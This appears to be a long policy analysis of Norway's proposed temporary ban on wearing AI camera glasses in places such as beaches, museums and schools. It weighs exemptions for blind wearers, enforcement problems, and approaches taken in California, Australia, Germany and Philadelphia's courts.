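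A rule based on how the glasses are used is fairer to careful wearers, but almost any careless wearer could say they thought nobody was in the picture, and a bystander couldn't check. Consent raises the same problem, because four friends on a beach can agree to film each other, but they can't agree for the family next to them. For a temporary law, a fixed list of places seems more workable, though the government would have to admit that the ban will sometimes forbid harmless filming.

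### Blind and partially sighted wearers

The Norwegian Association of the Blind (Blindeforbundet) has pressed for an exemption for blind people. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, Micaelsen said in September that he was open to one because blind people would need and benefit from such technology.

Blind wearers can ask the glasses what is in front of them and hear the answer through small speakers in the frame. The glasses can read out a menu, a letter or the label on a tin, or describe a room. Wearers can also start a video call through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The volunteer sees the view from the camera and can help them find a door. A phone can do most of this, but they would have to hold it and aim it at something they can't see, often with a cane or a guide dog's harness in the other hand. The glasses leave both hands free, and the camera points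 wherever the wearer's head turns.

In Ireland, Meta has donated 15,000 pairs of smart glasses to Vision Ireland for the people it works with, according to The Irish Times' *new campaign aims to ban smart glasses* (2026). The donation suggests that the exemption could soon matter to a sizeable group of blind and partially sighted wearers, but it does not show how many people use the glasses regularly or how well they work. AI assistants still make mistakes, and misreading the dose on a medicine bottle could do real harm.

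These wearers need an actual exemption, because the promise about risk-free use would rarely help them. The glasses are most useful in unfamiliar places full of other people, whom the camera will capture. A bystander's picture may still go to Meta's servers or to a volunteer, so the exemption would accept some of the harm the ban is meant to prevent. That seems reasonable if it lets a blind person find their way around a hospital, particularly as they are using the camera to see and don't need to keep the pictures.

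SV's exception for assistive devices is difficult to word. It would work for a product made only for blind people, but a blind wearer may well use the same Ray-Ban Meta glasses as a sighted teenager. If the exception covers that model, the teenager is exempt too. If it covers only glasses supplied by the public welfare agency NAV, a blind man who bought his own from an optician would not be exempt.

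It would be better to exempt the visually impaired wearer, and only for help with seeing or finding the way. The wearer could then call a volunteer or ask the AI assistant to describe a room, but would not be allowed to save videos of other people for fun. Staff could not tell which of these the wearer was doing, so the limit would mainly help if someone later found a video.

The government would exempt "vulnerable groups", by which it presumably means people with disabilities. The term is a strange choice, since the children in kindergartens and patients in hospitals whom the ban is supposed to protect are vulnerable too. Besides blind people, the exemption could cover people who cannot hold a phone, deaf people who read live captions on a built-in screen, and people with brain injuries who need help remembering what just happened. Meta's request to take account of users who get great value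 from the glasses is much broader, and an exemption on those terms would leave little of the ban.

### "Socially beneficial" uses

The English and Norwegian accounts of the remaining exceptions differ. ABC News reported that the government was considering exceptions for vulnerable groups so that "socially beneficial uses" could be permitted, which sounds like a single exemption. The ministry's own sentence, as quoted by Digi.no, gives two purposes, exempting vulnerable groups and allowing socially useful use in limited cases.

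Under the Norwegian wording, people without disabilities could also qualify. An ambulance crew might use the glasses to show a patient's injuries to a hospital doctor, or an electrician might get remote help with a fault in a school. The government has not named any such uses. It could list exempt uses in the law, which would be predictable but would probably leave some out. It could also let an authority grant permits, which would be more flexible but would require an office to handle applications under a law that may last only a year or two.

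If the law uses the phrase, it should define it, because a man who films strangers in a shopping centre to expose bad parking or rude customers may sincerely believe he is helping society.

### Four hard cases

A blind visitor to a museum might wear AI glasses to hear the labels and descriptions of the paintings. Museums are on the government's list of places the ban would cover, and she cannot promise to keep other visitors out of the picture, so she would break the law without an exemption. She is the clearest example of someone an exemption should help, and the other visitors would lose little, since they are dressed, passing through and probably used to cameras. Her case also shows how weak the argument for including museums is, and leaving them out would spare her from having to explain her eyesight to a guard.

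Suppose a father wants to use AI glasses to film his daughter's football match from the sideline. The list covers both sporting events and events for children. He has no disability, and the ministry is unlikely to accept that a family video benefits society. The promise about private use does not help him because a public football pitch is not a private setting. A seven-a-side match has fourteen children on the pitch, so he would need permission from many parents, about half of whom he has probably never met. The ban would therefore apply, and he would have to film with his phone instead.

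He might find this absurd, because the phone records the same fourteen children, but a coach who sees the phone can ask him to stop if one of them lives at a secret address. That benefit is real but modest for an ordinary match. The ministry will have to decide whether it justifies making an offence of something many parents will do without thinking.

A reporter covering a political speech in a park could do nearly all of her work with a visible camera or phone, which the ban would not affect, so the press would lose little. But if she were investigating security guards who beat up members of the audience, she might need a hidden camera, because the guards would behave themselves in front of a visible one. The Norwegian press's code of ethics, Vær varsom-plakaten, allows hidden cameras only in exceptional cases, where they are the only way to reveal something of essential importance to society.

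The bill could borrow that standard for its socially useful exceptions, which would protect the investigation without letting every reporter wear the glasses at concerts. But Norway does not license journalists, and a volunteer who documents the same violence for a human rights group may have an equally good reason to record. An exemption based on the purpose of the recording, rather than on a press card, would treat them alike.

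A tourist wearing AI glasses on a beach in Lofoten might film only the sea. If the law forbids wearing the glasses on beaches, he breaks it, however careful he is. If it allows use where nobody risks being filmed, he probably complies until a swimmer surfaces in front of him. People behind him cannot tell that he is filming only the water, and some of them were in his view as he walked there.

The tourist is also the least likely of the four to have heard of the ban. He may come from a country where he can wear the glasses almost anywhere, and he may have no other pair with his prescription. Fining him would do little to protect anyone's privacy. A sign at the car park and a warning for a first breach would be more sensible.

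### Bans already in force

Schools, municipalities and companies have already acted, ahead of the Storting. Education minister Kari Nessa Nordtun's appeal in late August was not binding, so each of Norway's 357 municipalities can decide how to respond. Digi.no reported in September that more and more of them had followed it, but nobody seems to have published a count.

Oslo's schools have had a total ban on AI glasses since 27 August, though The Peninsula reported that the city did not announce it until 10 September. Midtgarden, a Conservative politician in the city, said Oslo refused to let its children become "extras in Meta's data collection". She added that people were already using the glasses in Norwegian playgrounds, and that looking into the issue was not the same as acting. Her complaint about data collection goes beyond secret filming, because Meta could still receive the pictures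 even if a bright light showed that the glasses were recording.

Fredrikstad introduced its temporary rule on 14 September. It first applied to schools, and the municipality then extended it to everyone who works with children and young people. Marianne Bekker, the municipal director responsible for children and young people's services, said that children and young people cannot use the glasses in the municipality's venues either. Her statement did not mention parents. A kindergarten employee who wears AI glasses at work would break the rule, but it is less clear whether a parent who wears them to collect a child would. The kindergarten could still ask the parent to take them off, since it decides who may come in.

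The company bans have other purposes, such as confidentiality at the bank DNB. Sissel Rinde, information director at the energy company Equinor, said the glasses posed several risks to information security and the working environment, according to Digi.no. Equinor's ban covers its offices and offshore facilities, TechSpot reported. Both companies have commercial secrets to protect as well as people's privacy, so their bans are only partial evidence that people need protection in public places such as parks.

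Draft rules at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) would ban all use of smart glasses, as well as hidden recording with other body-worn technology. Digi.no reported on 23 November that employees who wear the glasses while working for the university would face disciplinary measures, and that students could be excluded from campus. NTNU's director, Bjørn Haugstad, wants everyone to be able to move around campus without worrying about recording equipment that is hard to spot. He stressed that the university had not adopted the rules.

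Other institutions have made less progress. The Western Norway University of Applied Sciences expects to decide its position soon, the University of Agder may include the glasses in rules on recording and streaming lectures, and the University of Bergen has not decided. A national ban that covers universities would make some of this work unnecessary. Without one, a student could be excluded from NTNU in Trondheim for something that is allowed in Bergen. NTNU may also have to soften its draft, because Norwegian law lets universities exclude students only on certain grounds, and wearing the glasses may not be one of them.

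Reports of the Oslo, Fredrikstad, DNB and Equinor bans mention no exemption for blind pupils or employees. Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act requires schools and employers to make reasonable adjustments for people with disabilities, so a ban without exceptions could be unlawful if applied to a blind employee who needs the glasses to do her job. The ministry could ask these organisations whether anyone has requested an exemption and how they handled the request.

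### What the existing bans show about enforcement

All of these bans rely on an existing relationship between the enforcer and the people covered. A school can speak to a pupil and call his parents, and a company can warn an employee. Both know who the person is and will see him again. Enforcement is easiest for Equinor offshore, where everyone arrives by helicopter after a security check and the company can inspect what they bring. A beach lacks these conditions because it has no entrance and its visitors are strangers who leave by evening.

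The bans also show that an organisation can write a rule within days, but it is not yet clear whether the rules work. There seem to be no public figures on how many people schools or employers have stopped, how often the glasses were ordinary ones, or whether anyone has been punished. The bans have been in force for only a few months, but even a short survey of schools in Oslo and Fredrikstad would give the ministry better evidence than it has now.

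It is still unclear who would check for AI glasses nationally. At museums, shopping centres and gyms, the operator could do it, as under Norway's smoking ban. Whoever runs the premises must make sure that people follow the smoking rule, the municipality supervises, and staff can send out a smoker who ignores a warning. This model would be harder to apply to AI glasses, because everyone in the room can see and smell a cigarette, while a museum guard might have to look closely at hundreds of pairs of glasses a day.

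In parks and on beaches, enforcement would fall mostly to the police, who are unlikely to give it high priority. A ban there would depend largely on wearers obeying it voluntarily and on bystanders feeling entitled to speak up. It could still change behaviour, because telling a stranger that his glasses are illegal there is easier than explaining why they make you uncomfortable.

The penalty would affect police powers as well as deterrence. Norwegian police generally need reasonable suspicion of an offence punishable by prison before they can search someone. If the ban carried only a fine, which would be proportionate for a tourist or a father at a football match, the police could probably not search a wearer's phone for videos unless they also suspected a more serious offence, such as secretly recording other people's conversation. A higher maximum penalty would give the police more power,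 but it would also make wearing AI glasses in a shopping centre punishable by prison.

If wearing the glasses were itself an offence, the police would seldom need to search anyone. The least intrusive way to enforce the ban might be to let staff and police order wearers to take the glasses off, and to fine only those who refuse.

It is also unclear how wearers would prove that they are exempt. A white cane or guide dog would be enough proof for some blind people, but many partially sighted people use neither. Municipalities already issue a companion card, ledsagerbevis, to people with disabilities who need someone with them at cultural events, and the government could create a similar card for the glasses. Foreign visitors would not have one, and some wearers might leave their glasses at home rather than show a card at every museum, shop and clinic. Guards could instead accept the wearer's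 word unless they had a specific reason to doubt it. Some people would lie, though if a sighted person pretended to be blind in order to film strangers, the videos would be evidence against them.

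## How other governments and institutions have restricted recording glasses

Norway's ban would regulate places, so it depends on guards, lifeguards and police recognising a pair of glasses. Other governments and institutions have chosen different things to regulate, which changes who has to enforce the rule and what they have to prove. There are four main approaches:

- conduct: what the wearer does, such as filming a patient without permission
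- design: how the product works, such as whether the wearer can switch off the recording light
- disguise: whether a recording device looks like an ordinary object
- place: where people may bring or wear the glasses

### Conduct: California's vetoed bill

In February 2026, California state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced a bill on wearable recording devices. Its central rule prohibited using such a device to record someone without their explicit consent in any part of a place of business where that person could reasonably expect privacy. The rule covered offices and shops where the public receives goods or services. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), set a maximum penalty of a $1,500 fine and a year in jail. The same penalty applied to disabling a recording light in any location.

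*Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) described the bill as covering changing rooms, doctors' offices and other spaces that people generally consider private. The bill's text was narrower because it applied only to businesses. It clearly included a doctor's office and the fitting room of a clothes shop, and probably the changing room of a commercial gym, but not a public school, a beach or a playground. The man who filmed a sunbather in the earlier example could have done the same in California without breaking this rule.

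The bill defined "capturing" someone as storing sound or video of them, or transmitting it to another person. Temporary processing did not count, so a patient in a waiting room could have asked the glasses' AI assistant to translate a form. It is less clear whether the bill would have applied if the glasses had sent the picture to Meta's servers and a contractor had later looked at it.

An exemption let people with disabilities use assistive technology to take part in daily life. It depended on who was using the device and why, rather than on its model, and Norway's ministry could copy it almost unchanged.

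The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 14, and the Senate by 29 to 10 in its final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him conceding that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response". But he objected that the bill included certain smartwatches and other common devices, which could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also pointed out that California already prohibits recording people where they reasonably expect privacy. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had opposed the bill with a similar argument about existing law.

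The objection about smartwatches applies mainly to another part of the bill, which would have required every wearable recording device on sale in California from 2028 to have a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. Companies might have had to redesign watches that nobody had complained about. The objection is much weaker against the rule on recording people, because a patient secretly recorded with a watch is no better off than one recorded with glasses.

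Newsom had a better case for relying on existing law than the Norwegian ministers who did so in the summer. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), whereas Norway's Penal Code lets people secretly record conversations they take part in. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026) found "significant gaps" in existing protections and stressed how closely the glasses resemble ordinary eyewear. That resemblance makes secret recording harder to detect, but creating a new offence would not make it easier.

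The legislative session ended on 30 November, so Reyes would need to introduce a new bill. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor would decide whether to sign it. Newsom's office declined to tell Sataua whether he would have supported a narrower version.

Louisiana passed a law this year requiring people who wear smart glasses to tell the person they are talking to if they are recording or transcribing the conversation, with some exceptions. The law appears to cover many of the pick-up videos that the University of Sydney researchers studied. Norway's rule on secretly recording conversations largely does not cover those videos. Louisiana's law would not apply when a stranger films a woman without speaking to her.

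### Design: Australia's proposals for the light

On 31 August 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, proposed that the glasses have recording lights that wearers cannot disable, clearer signals that they are recording, and automatic blurring of people who have not consented. Thairath Online describes the measures both as industry guidelines and as proposals, and mentions no penalty for companies that ignore them. The government said the discussions did not include an import ban.

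Australians could therefore keep buying the glasses and wearing them at the beach. Meta's light already has no off switch, but a binding rule against disabling it would prevent Meta from weakening that safeguard later and require makers of cheaper glasses to adopt it. The rule would not make the light easier to notice.

Blurring faces would protect people who didn't notice they were being filmed, and it would make a video much less useful to someone trying to find out a stranger's name. But the glasses would have to distinguish people who had consented from those who hadn't, and the experimental BystandARIA system made mistakes at this even in controlled tests. Manufacturers could blur everyone by default, but then if a father filmed a football match, every child's face would be blurred, including his daughter's. To leave only her face visible, the glasses would have to recognise her, so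 this privacy protection would require facial recognition.

Regulators have already influenced the design once without a special law. Ireland's data protection authority criticised the recording light on the 2021 Ray-Ban Stories, and Meta made it larger on the next model, according to Nicolaus's *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (2026). European authorities still disagree about whether the larger light is good enough. On 13 October 2026, an EU data protection body warned about secret filming with smart glasses and called for a "clear warning" to other people, ntv reported in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor heimlichen Filmaufnahmen durch Smart Glasses* (2026). Manufacturers would need a more exact standard, such as a minimum brightness at ten metres in sunlight.

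A Pennsylvania bill would require a visible recording signal and ban devices that use other people's biometric data to identify them. It addresses identification much more directly than the California bill or the Australian proposals, and resembles the facial recognition rule that Karianne Tung suggested in Norway. A state House committee advanced the bill in October, but according to Sataua it had gone no further by the end of that month.

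### Disguise: Germany's rule on hidden recording devices

Germany already has a law that could remove AI glasses from the shops. Section 8 of its telecommunications and digital services data protection act, the TDDDG, forbids people to possess, make, sell or import certain disguised recording devices. DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*, an unofficial translation, gives two conditions:

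1. The device imitates another object or is disguised as an everyday one.
2. For that reason, or because of how it works, it is "particularly suitable for and intended for" secretly recording people's images or private speech.

The law makes it easier to prove the manufacturer's intentions under the second condition. A device counts as intended for secret recording if the people affected cannot clearly recognise its recording function in normal use. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison, according to Köver (2026) in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?*. Advertising a device as suitable for secret recording is also illegal.

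The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has used these powers mostly against toys and spy gadgets. Reuter (2026) recalls in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* that the agency classified a talking doll called Cayla as a surveillance device in 2017. It also banned the sale and possession of children's smartwatches under an earlier version of the rule, according to CMS's *Can high-tech toys turn your child into James Bond?*. More recently, it has found a flower basket with a spy camera and an electric shaver that can film.

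The Bundesnetzagentur (2024) explained that Germany bans smart everyday products that can record without people noticing and send the recording to another device by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It applied the ban to smart glasses that give no light or sound signal when they photograph or film, so these glasses are illegal throughout Germany, even if the owner only wears them at home.

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a light, and in August 2026 the regulator said that the conditions for a ban were not met. Its staff had looked at several models from different distances and in different lighting. They concluded that from up to five metres away, a bystander could clearly tell that the glasses were recording. Nicolaus asked to see the inspection records, but the regulator refused and said it had no plans to publish them.

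Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its specialists took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer and reported in September that whether people notice the light depends on distance, viewing angle and lighting. In their view, even a visible light does not tell people enough about what happens to their data, so wearers would also have to speak to people or show a sign. According to Reuter, the authority concluded that recording anyone outside the wearer's close family and friends would rarely be lawful. Poland's authority is more lenient.

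The two German authorities were partly answering different questions. The Bundesnetzagentur had to decide whether people could recognise the recording function, while Hamburg also considered whether they knew enough to consent. A light could show that the glasses are recording without telling people enough to consent. But the authorities also disagree on whether people can see the light, and on that point Hamburg's published report is better evidence than an inspection whose records outsiders cannot check. The inspectors also knew to look for the light, and they tested it at five metres, which is a short distance on a beach.

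The accounts of the inspection do not mention the pictures that newer glasses take for the AI assistant with the light off. The glasses can send these pictures to another device without a bystander noticing, which seems to meet both parts of the regulator's 2024 test. The regulator could argue that a picture taken for the assistant is not a recording, but that distinction would be hard to explain to the person pictured.

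In August, HateAid, a German organisation that advises victims of digital violence, filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, including the optician chain Fielmann. It argues that selling the glasses may already be a crime. Köver reported at the time that no court had settled the question and that the regulator had no formal case open.

### Germany since October

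In November campaigners gave members of the German parliament nearly 200,000 signatures for a ban on camera glasses that allow secret recording, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Fast 200.000 Unterschriften gegen Spanner-Brillen* (2026). The Bundestag's *Abgeordnete sehen Regelungsbedarf bei Smart Glasses* (2026) reported on 12 November that the parliamentary groups agreed the glasses needed regulation, but that nobody had yet proposed a specific amendment to the TDDDG.

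Eight days later the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, asked for the disguise rule to cover devices "technically suited" to recording unnoticed. It was responding to a government bill on digital violence, which would also create new offences for secret voyeuristic recordings. Köver (2026) writes in *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses* that the change would probably ban many popular models. The Bundesrat wants an exception for people with impaired sight who use the glasses as an aid. It also wants the government to push for EU rules on minimum technical standards, including protection against covering or disabling the warning signal.

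The new wording would need care, because a phone propped against a coffee cup is also technically suited to recording unnoticed, and so is nearly every laptop. The law could cover the glasses but not the phone if it kept the condition that the device must be disguised as something else. A Norwegian definition limited to disguised devices would work in much the same way.

The Bundesrat's request does not change the law, and a German ban seems unlikely soon. In *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen* (2026), the industry association Bitkom supports the aim of preventing secret recordings but opposes a blanket ban. *Rufe nach strengeren Regeln für Smart Glasses* (2026) reported that members of the Bundestag from the CDU/CSU, the Social Democrats and the Greens also rejected a ban in late November, though they wanted to make secret filming harder. The CDU/CSU and the Social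 Democrats together won a majority of the seats in 2025. If these members speak for their parties, better warning signals are more likely than a ban.

### Place: the Philadelphia courts

The closest existing model for Norway's proposal is a much smaller ban in Philadelphia's court system. Since spring 2026, all of the system's courthouses and offices have prohibited eyewear that can record video and sound. The ban applies even when the glasses are switched off, and even to people who need them to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week* reports that the courts wanted to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation by people who might record them.

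Phones and laptops can also record witnesses, but the courts let visitors bring them in if they switch them off and put them away. The courts are stricter about glasses because they are difficult to detect in courtrooms, a court spokesman, Martin O'Rourke, explained. Norway's government gives the same reason for its proposed ban.

Staff can refuse entry to anyone with smart glasses or remove them from the building. The police can also arrest the wearer, who may face a charge of criminal contempt. Only people with prior written permission from a judge or the court's leadership may be exempt, and they can prove it by showing the letter at the door. But a blind witness has to apply in advance, and Norway could not reasonably ask blind people to write to every museum and shopping centre they want to visit.

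Before the ban began, it was unclear whether the courts would introduce extra checks to find the glasses. There seems to be no public information on how many pairs staff have found since, or on whether anyone has faced a contempt charge. Courts in Hawaii, Wisconsin and North Carolina have also introduced bans. Judges elsewhere can act without a specific rule. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his colleagues came to a trial in Los Angeles wearing the company's glasses, the judge ordered them to take the glasses off and threatened anyone who had recorded the proceedings with contempt of court.

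A courthouse is unusually well suited to such a ban because it has few entrances, armed officers and often a security check, and because filming witnesses may put them in real danger. The Philadelphia ban, like those at Norwegian schools and companies, is therefore poor evidence that a ban would work on a beach.

Other institutions have made rules for their own staff. According to Nicolaus, US immigration officers wore Meta's glasses during operations until their agency, ICE, banned the glasses. An agency can enforce such a rule through ordinary discipline, much as Equinor and DNB can in Norway.

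Bars and cinemas banned Google Glass, a head-worn computer with a camera and a small screen above one eye, from their premises over a decade ago. The 5 Point Café in Seattle announced its ban in 2013, before most people could buy the device. Cinema chains followed in 2014, mainly to prevent piracy. Early that year, federal agents questioned a man at an Ohio cinema who was wearing Google Glass because it held his prescription lenses, and found that he had not recorded the film. Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015, so these businesses never had to enforce their bans against a product that millions of people owned. The bans were also easier to enforce because staff could recognise Google Glass from across a room.

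### Would Norway's be the first national ban?

On the day of Norway's announcement, McNeal (2026) suggested in *The first national ban on smart glasses could happen soon* that the proposal "could be the first national ban we see". That depends on what counts as a ban, because Germany's national disguise rule already forbids people to own smart glasses that record without any signal. The German rule is stricter on ownership than the Norwegian proposal, which would leave all models legal to own.

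Norway could still be the first country to pass a national ban on wearing AI glasses in specified public places. The bans in Philadelphia and other American courts are local, Louisiana's law applies to one state, and the German and Australian proposals do not concern particular places. However, nobody seems to have compared the laws of all countries, and many have rules on hidden cameras that might apply to the glasses. Norway has also not passed its ban yet, so another country could pass one first, before spring.

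### Which harms the approaches address

The table compares how the main example of each approach deals with the harms of being recorded, having the recording published and being identified without knowing it. It also shows whether enforcing the rule requires proof that the wearer recorded someone.

| Approach | Unnoticed recording | Publication | Identification | Proof of a recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
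| Conduct: California's bill | Forbidden in private parts of offices and shops | Only by deterring the recording | Only by deterring the recording | Yes, except for disabling the light |
| Design: Australia's proposals | Still possible, but easier to notice | Less harmful if the glasses blur faces | Harder if the glasses blur faces | No, an inspector can test the product |
| Disguise: Germany's rule | Harder, because devices without a recognisable signal are illegal | Only by preventing the recording | Only by preventing the recording | No, the regulator can assess the model |
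| Place: Philadelphia's ban | Prevented in court buildings if guards find the glasses | Only by preventing the recording | Only by preventing the recording | No, having the glasses there is enough |

Australia's face blurring is the only measure in the table that would still protect people after the wearer had recorded them. The other rules apply only before or during recording. They would not cover a stranger who runs an old holiday photo through a face search engine, or a clip filmed with a phone. Pennsylvania's bill would restrict only identification by the device itself.

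A rule that requires proof of a recording is fairest to wearers. A tourist who films only the sea in Lofoten would not break a Norwegian version of California's bill, but he could break a ban on wearing the glasses at beaches. The bill would protect a woman on the same beach much less than the ban would, because it would help her only if someone could prove that he had filmed her.

The German approach avoids this problem because the regulator makes only one decision for each model. Nobody has to search a beach bag or argue about what someone was filming. But a mistake could have serious consequences, because a decision against Ray-Ban Meta glasses would make it illegal to own them, even for people who never record strangers. That may help explain why the regulator has been more willing to act against dolls and shavers than against a popular product from a large optician.

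California's ban on disabling the recording light falls between these extremes. An examination of the glasses could show that someone had drilled out the light, so the police would not need to find a video or a victim. The rule would not affect the tourist or a blind museum visitor who left the light alone. It would not help bystanders who fail to notice a working light, but the Storting could add it to a ban on the glasses in certain places without burdening honest wearers much.

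## The case for and against a temporary ban

Norway's government intends to replace its ban, unlike the lawmakers and courts that wrote the foreign rules. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) announced the ban together with the expert group that is to advise on its successor. Micaelsen hasn't set out his reasons as a formal argument, but they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

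1. AI glasses are spreading before Norway has rules made for them.
2. The harm they can do is hard to undo.
3. Good permanent rules require expert study, which takes time.
4. A ban limited to some places costs little in the meantime.
5. The Storting should therefore pass a temporary ban before the experts have finished.

Tung made the fullest Norwegian case against a ban in August, when she was still minister. She argued against a general ban on the glasses themselves, so only part of her case applies to her successor's proposal. SV and the Consumer Council have asked for more than a ban in selected places.

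### Spreading before there are rules

In a Digi.no opinion piece, *Vi skal regulere teknologien* (2026), Tung argued that existing law already applies to the glasses. She wrote that what was illegal before does not become legal because the technology is new, and that the same rules apply whether someone films with a phone, a pen with a camera or a pair of glasses. She argued that legislators would "constantly be regulating yesterday's technology" if they wrote new rules for each product.

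In *Karianne Tung har snudd, men Meta har tiden på sin side*, Nygård-Hansen (2026), a commentator for the trade publication Computerworld, argues against relying on existing law: "Criminal law is little help if you never discover you have been filmed." Existing law also has gaps, most clearly for silent filming on a beach. Two weeks after her opinion piece, Tung herself wanted stricter rules, though she still opposed a ban.

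The complaint that the ban will come too late is harder to answer. Nygård-Hansen raised it against Tung's plan, arguing that Tung had chosen the slowest political tool available and that the glasses would become a normal part of everyday life while experts advised, the ministry studied and everyone else commented. Micaelsen's plan skips only the expert advice. The government aims to have a draft before the Storting in spring 2027, Digi.no reported, so the ban could hardly take effect before that summer. People may keep buying the glasses both before and after it does.

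A temporary ban could be worthwhile if it affects where people get used to wearing AI glasses. Keeping the glasses out of swimming pools is easier while few visitors own a pair than after half of them do. Some customers may also decide not to buy glasses they cannot wear to a concert or a museum. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either, and both get weaker the longer the bill takes to pass.

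### Harm that is hard to undo

The second premise is the government's strongest. If Norway bans the glasses from beaches and hardly anyone turns out to have misused them, the Storting can lift the ban, and wearers will have lost some convenience for a year or two. But if Norway waits and misuse turns out to be common, it will be too late to recall the videos people have already taken.

A video filmed with a phone is just as impossible to recall once it spreads, yet hardly anyone wants to ban phones from beaches. The fact that a video can't be recalled therefore supports a ban on AI glasses only if people notice a raised phone but often miss the glasses. The argument also requires some estimate of how often wearers secretly film others, and the evidence so far shows only that some do. Even a small risk of secret filming justifies caution in a changing room, but it justifies very little in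 a museum, where the worst likely outcome is that a stranger appears in someone's video of a painting.

Tung accepted precaution for one use of the glasses, facial recognition. In her August piece, she wrote that nobody should activate the glasses for this purpose and that Norway had to act on the precautionary principle in this case. Two weeks later, in *Smartbriller og liknende enheter skal reguleres*, Tung (2026) wrote that the link between the data that companies already hold and facial recognition on the street frightened her most. She wanted the experts to look specifically at a ban on it.

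A practical weakness of her position is that a ban on facial recognition in the glasses would not affect separate search services or protect a woman if a clip of her is posted on Instagram without a name attached. But it would apply on every street in Norway, while the government's ban would not cover the streets outside parks. The two measures deal with different harms, and the Storting could pass both.

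### Acting before the experts have reported

The ministry has not decided which devices the temporary law should cover, and it wants experts to answer that question as well as find out which rules would work. It is therefore fair to ask how the ministry already knows what to ban. Tung's approach of studying the issue before legislating avoids this problem.

But having no special rule in the meantime is also a choice, and the harm falls on bystanders. According to Digi.no, SV's Mirell Høyer-Berntsen called the glasses a "game changer" for privacy and regarded waiting, rather than a ban, as the experiment. Governments often act on incomplete knowledge when the measure is easy to reverse. Expert advice is also much less necessary for some places than for others. Cameras clearly don't belong in a shower, but the case for including shopping centres depends on facts that nobody has yet collected,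 such as how many people notice the recording light.

That suggests limiting a temporary law to places where the answer is already clear. The government has instead proposed a long list of places, so the experts will have to study the use of AI glasses in parks and museums where wearing them is an offence. They could still learn from the ban if the ministry planned for it in advance, for example by having a few swimming pools and museums record how many wearers they stopped, how many objected and how many were wearing ordinary glasses.

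A temporary ban may also influence the expert group's advice. Once it is in force, experts who recommend lifting it will look as if they are taking protection away from children, even if they would never have proposed the ban themselves. But if the group reported after another year or two of unrestricted sales, it would face the opposite pressure from a much larger number of owners.

### Do temporary bans end?

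Opponents of temporary laws often say that such laws tend to become permanent. Norway's rules on e-cigarettes are a partial example. According to the European Commission's *Udkast til forskrifter om fortsat forbud mod e-cigaretter mv. med nikotin*, the Danish version of a notification record, Norway had banned e-cigarettes with nicotine since 1989 under a general ban on new nicotine products. In 2021 it replaced the general ban with an approval scheme but kept the e-cigarette ban in a temporary provision, until the EU's rules on such products took effect in Norway. The ministry then proposed to make the ban permanent and extend it to e-cigarettes without nicotine.

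The earlier ban is an imperfect example of a new temporary measure, because it was already 32 years old when the government labelled it temporary. The provision was to last until another event occurred, and the ministry could propose keeping and extending it before it lapsed. The ban on AI glasses would similarly end once permanent rules are ready. It is not yet known whether the expert group has any members.

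Norway has also let a temporary law expire. In March 2020 the government asked the Storting for an emergency law that would give it wide powers during the pandemic for six months. The Storting cut this to one month, extended the law once and let it lapse at the end of May. The law would have continued only if members had voted to extend it again.

The bill on AI glasses could use the same method and set an end date two years ahead. A minister who is confident that the ban is temporary has little reason to refuse one. With an end date, a late expert report would put pressure on the ministry rather than on wearers. The law might lapse before its replacement was ready, but the government could ask for an extension and explain the delay.

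### Honest wearers and secret filmers

The ban would cause most people little inconvenience because they do not own AI glasses. For owners, the inconvenience would depend on how they use them. Someone who wears them to film holidays can use a phone instead, while someone whose only prescription glasses are AI glasses may have to buy another pair.

In November, Meta's wearables chief, Alex Himel, was "not particularly enthusiastic" about the ban, Resvoll reported, and wanted users who get great value from the glasses to be considered. He has a commercial interest, because people have less reason to buy glasses they can use in fewer places, but the loss to users would still be real. Tung had similarly written that rules must stop misuse "without ruining things for those who really benefit".

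Nilsen (2026), in *Karianne Tung ser verden gjennom rosenrøde Meta-briller*, answers the most serious version of this objection. Nilsen, who edits Digi.no, had planned to use the word *pervobriller* in a column's title until she saw a report about Siri Rudlende, a blind woman. The glasses seem to work like a pair of eyes for Rudlende, reading text aloud and explaining colours. The nickname now felt disrespectful to Nilsen, but she still wanted a ban, because the law can forbid the glasses while exempting blind people. She is right in principle, but Rudlende might still have to explain herself to a guard in every shopping centre, which is a drawback of the ban even if every guard lets her in.

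The other complaint is that only honest wearers will obey the ban, while people who film secretly will ignore it. Every criminal law has this problem to some degree, but it is worse when the police cannot easily catch the people the law is mainly meant to stop.

Yet even if only honest people obeyed a ban, it could make the others easier to find. Suppose fifty people on a crowded beach wear AI glasses, and one of them is filming strangers but looks like the other forty-nine. If forty-five of those others left their glasses at home, a lifeguard who saw a pair would have far better grounds for asking about it, and would not need to prove that anyone had filmed anything. The man might switch to a phone, which would be an improvement because people could see him holding it up. But the ban would not help against him if he bought a better-hidden camera instead.

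The ban can only have this effect if lifeguards and bathers can recognise the glasses. If they can't, it will mostly burden people who read about it and comply. That seems more likely to me on an open beach than at a gym, where staff at the door could at least look at each face.

### Should the law regulate conduct or technology?

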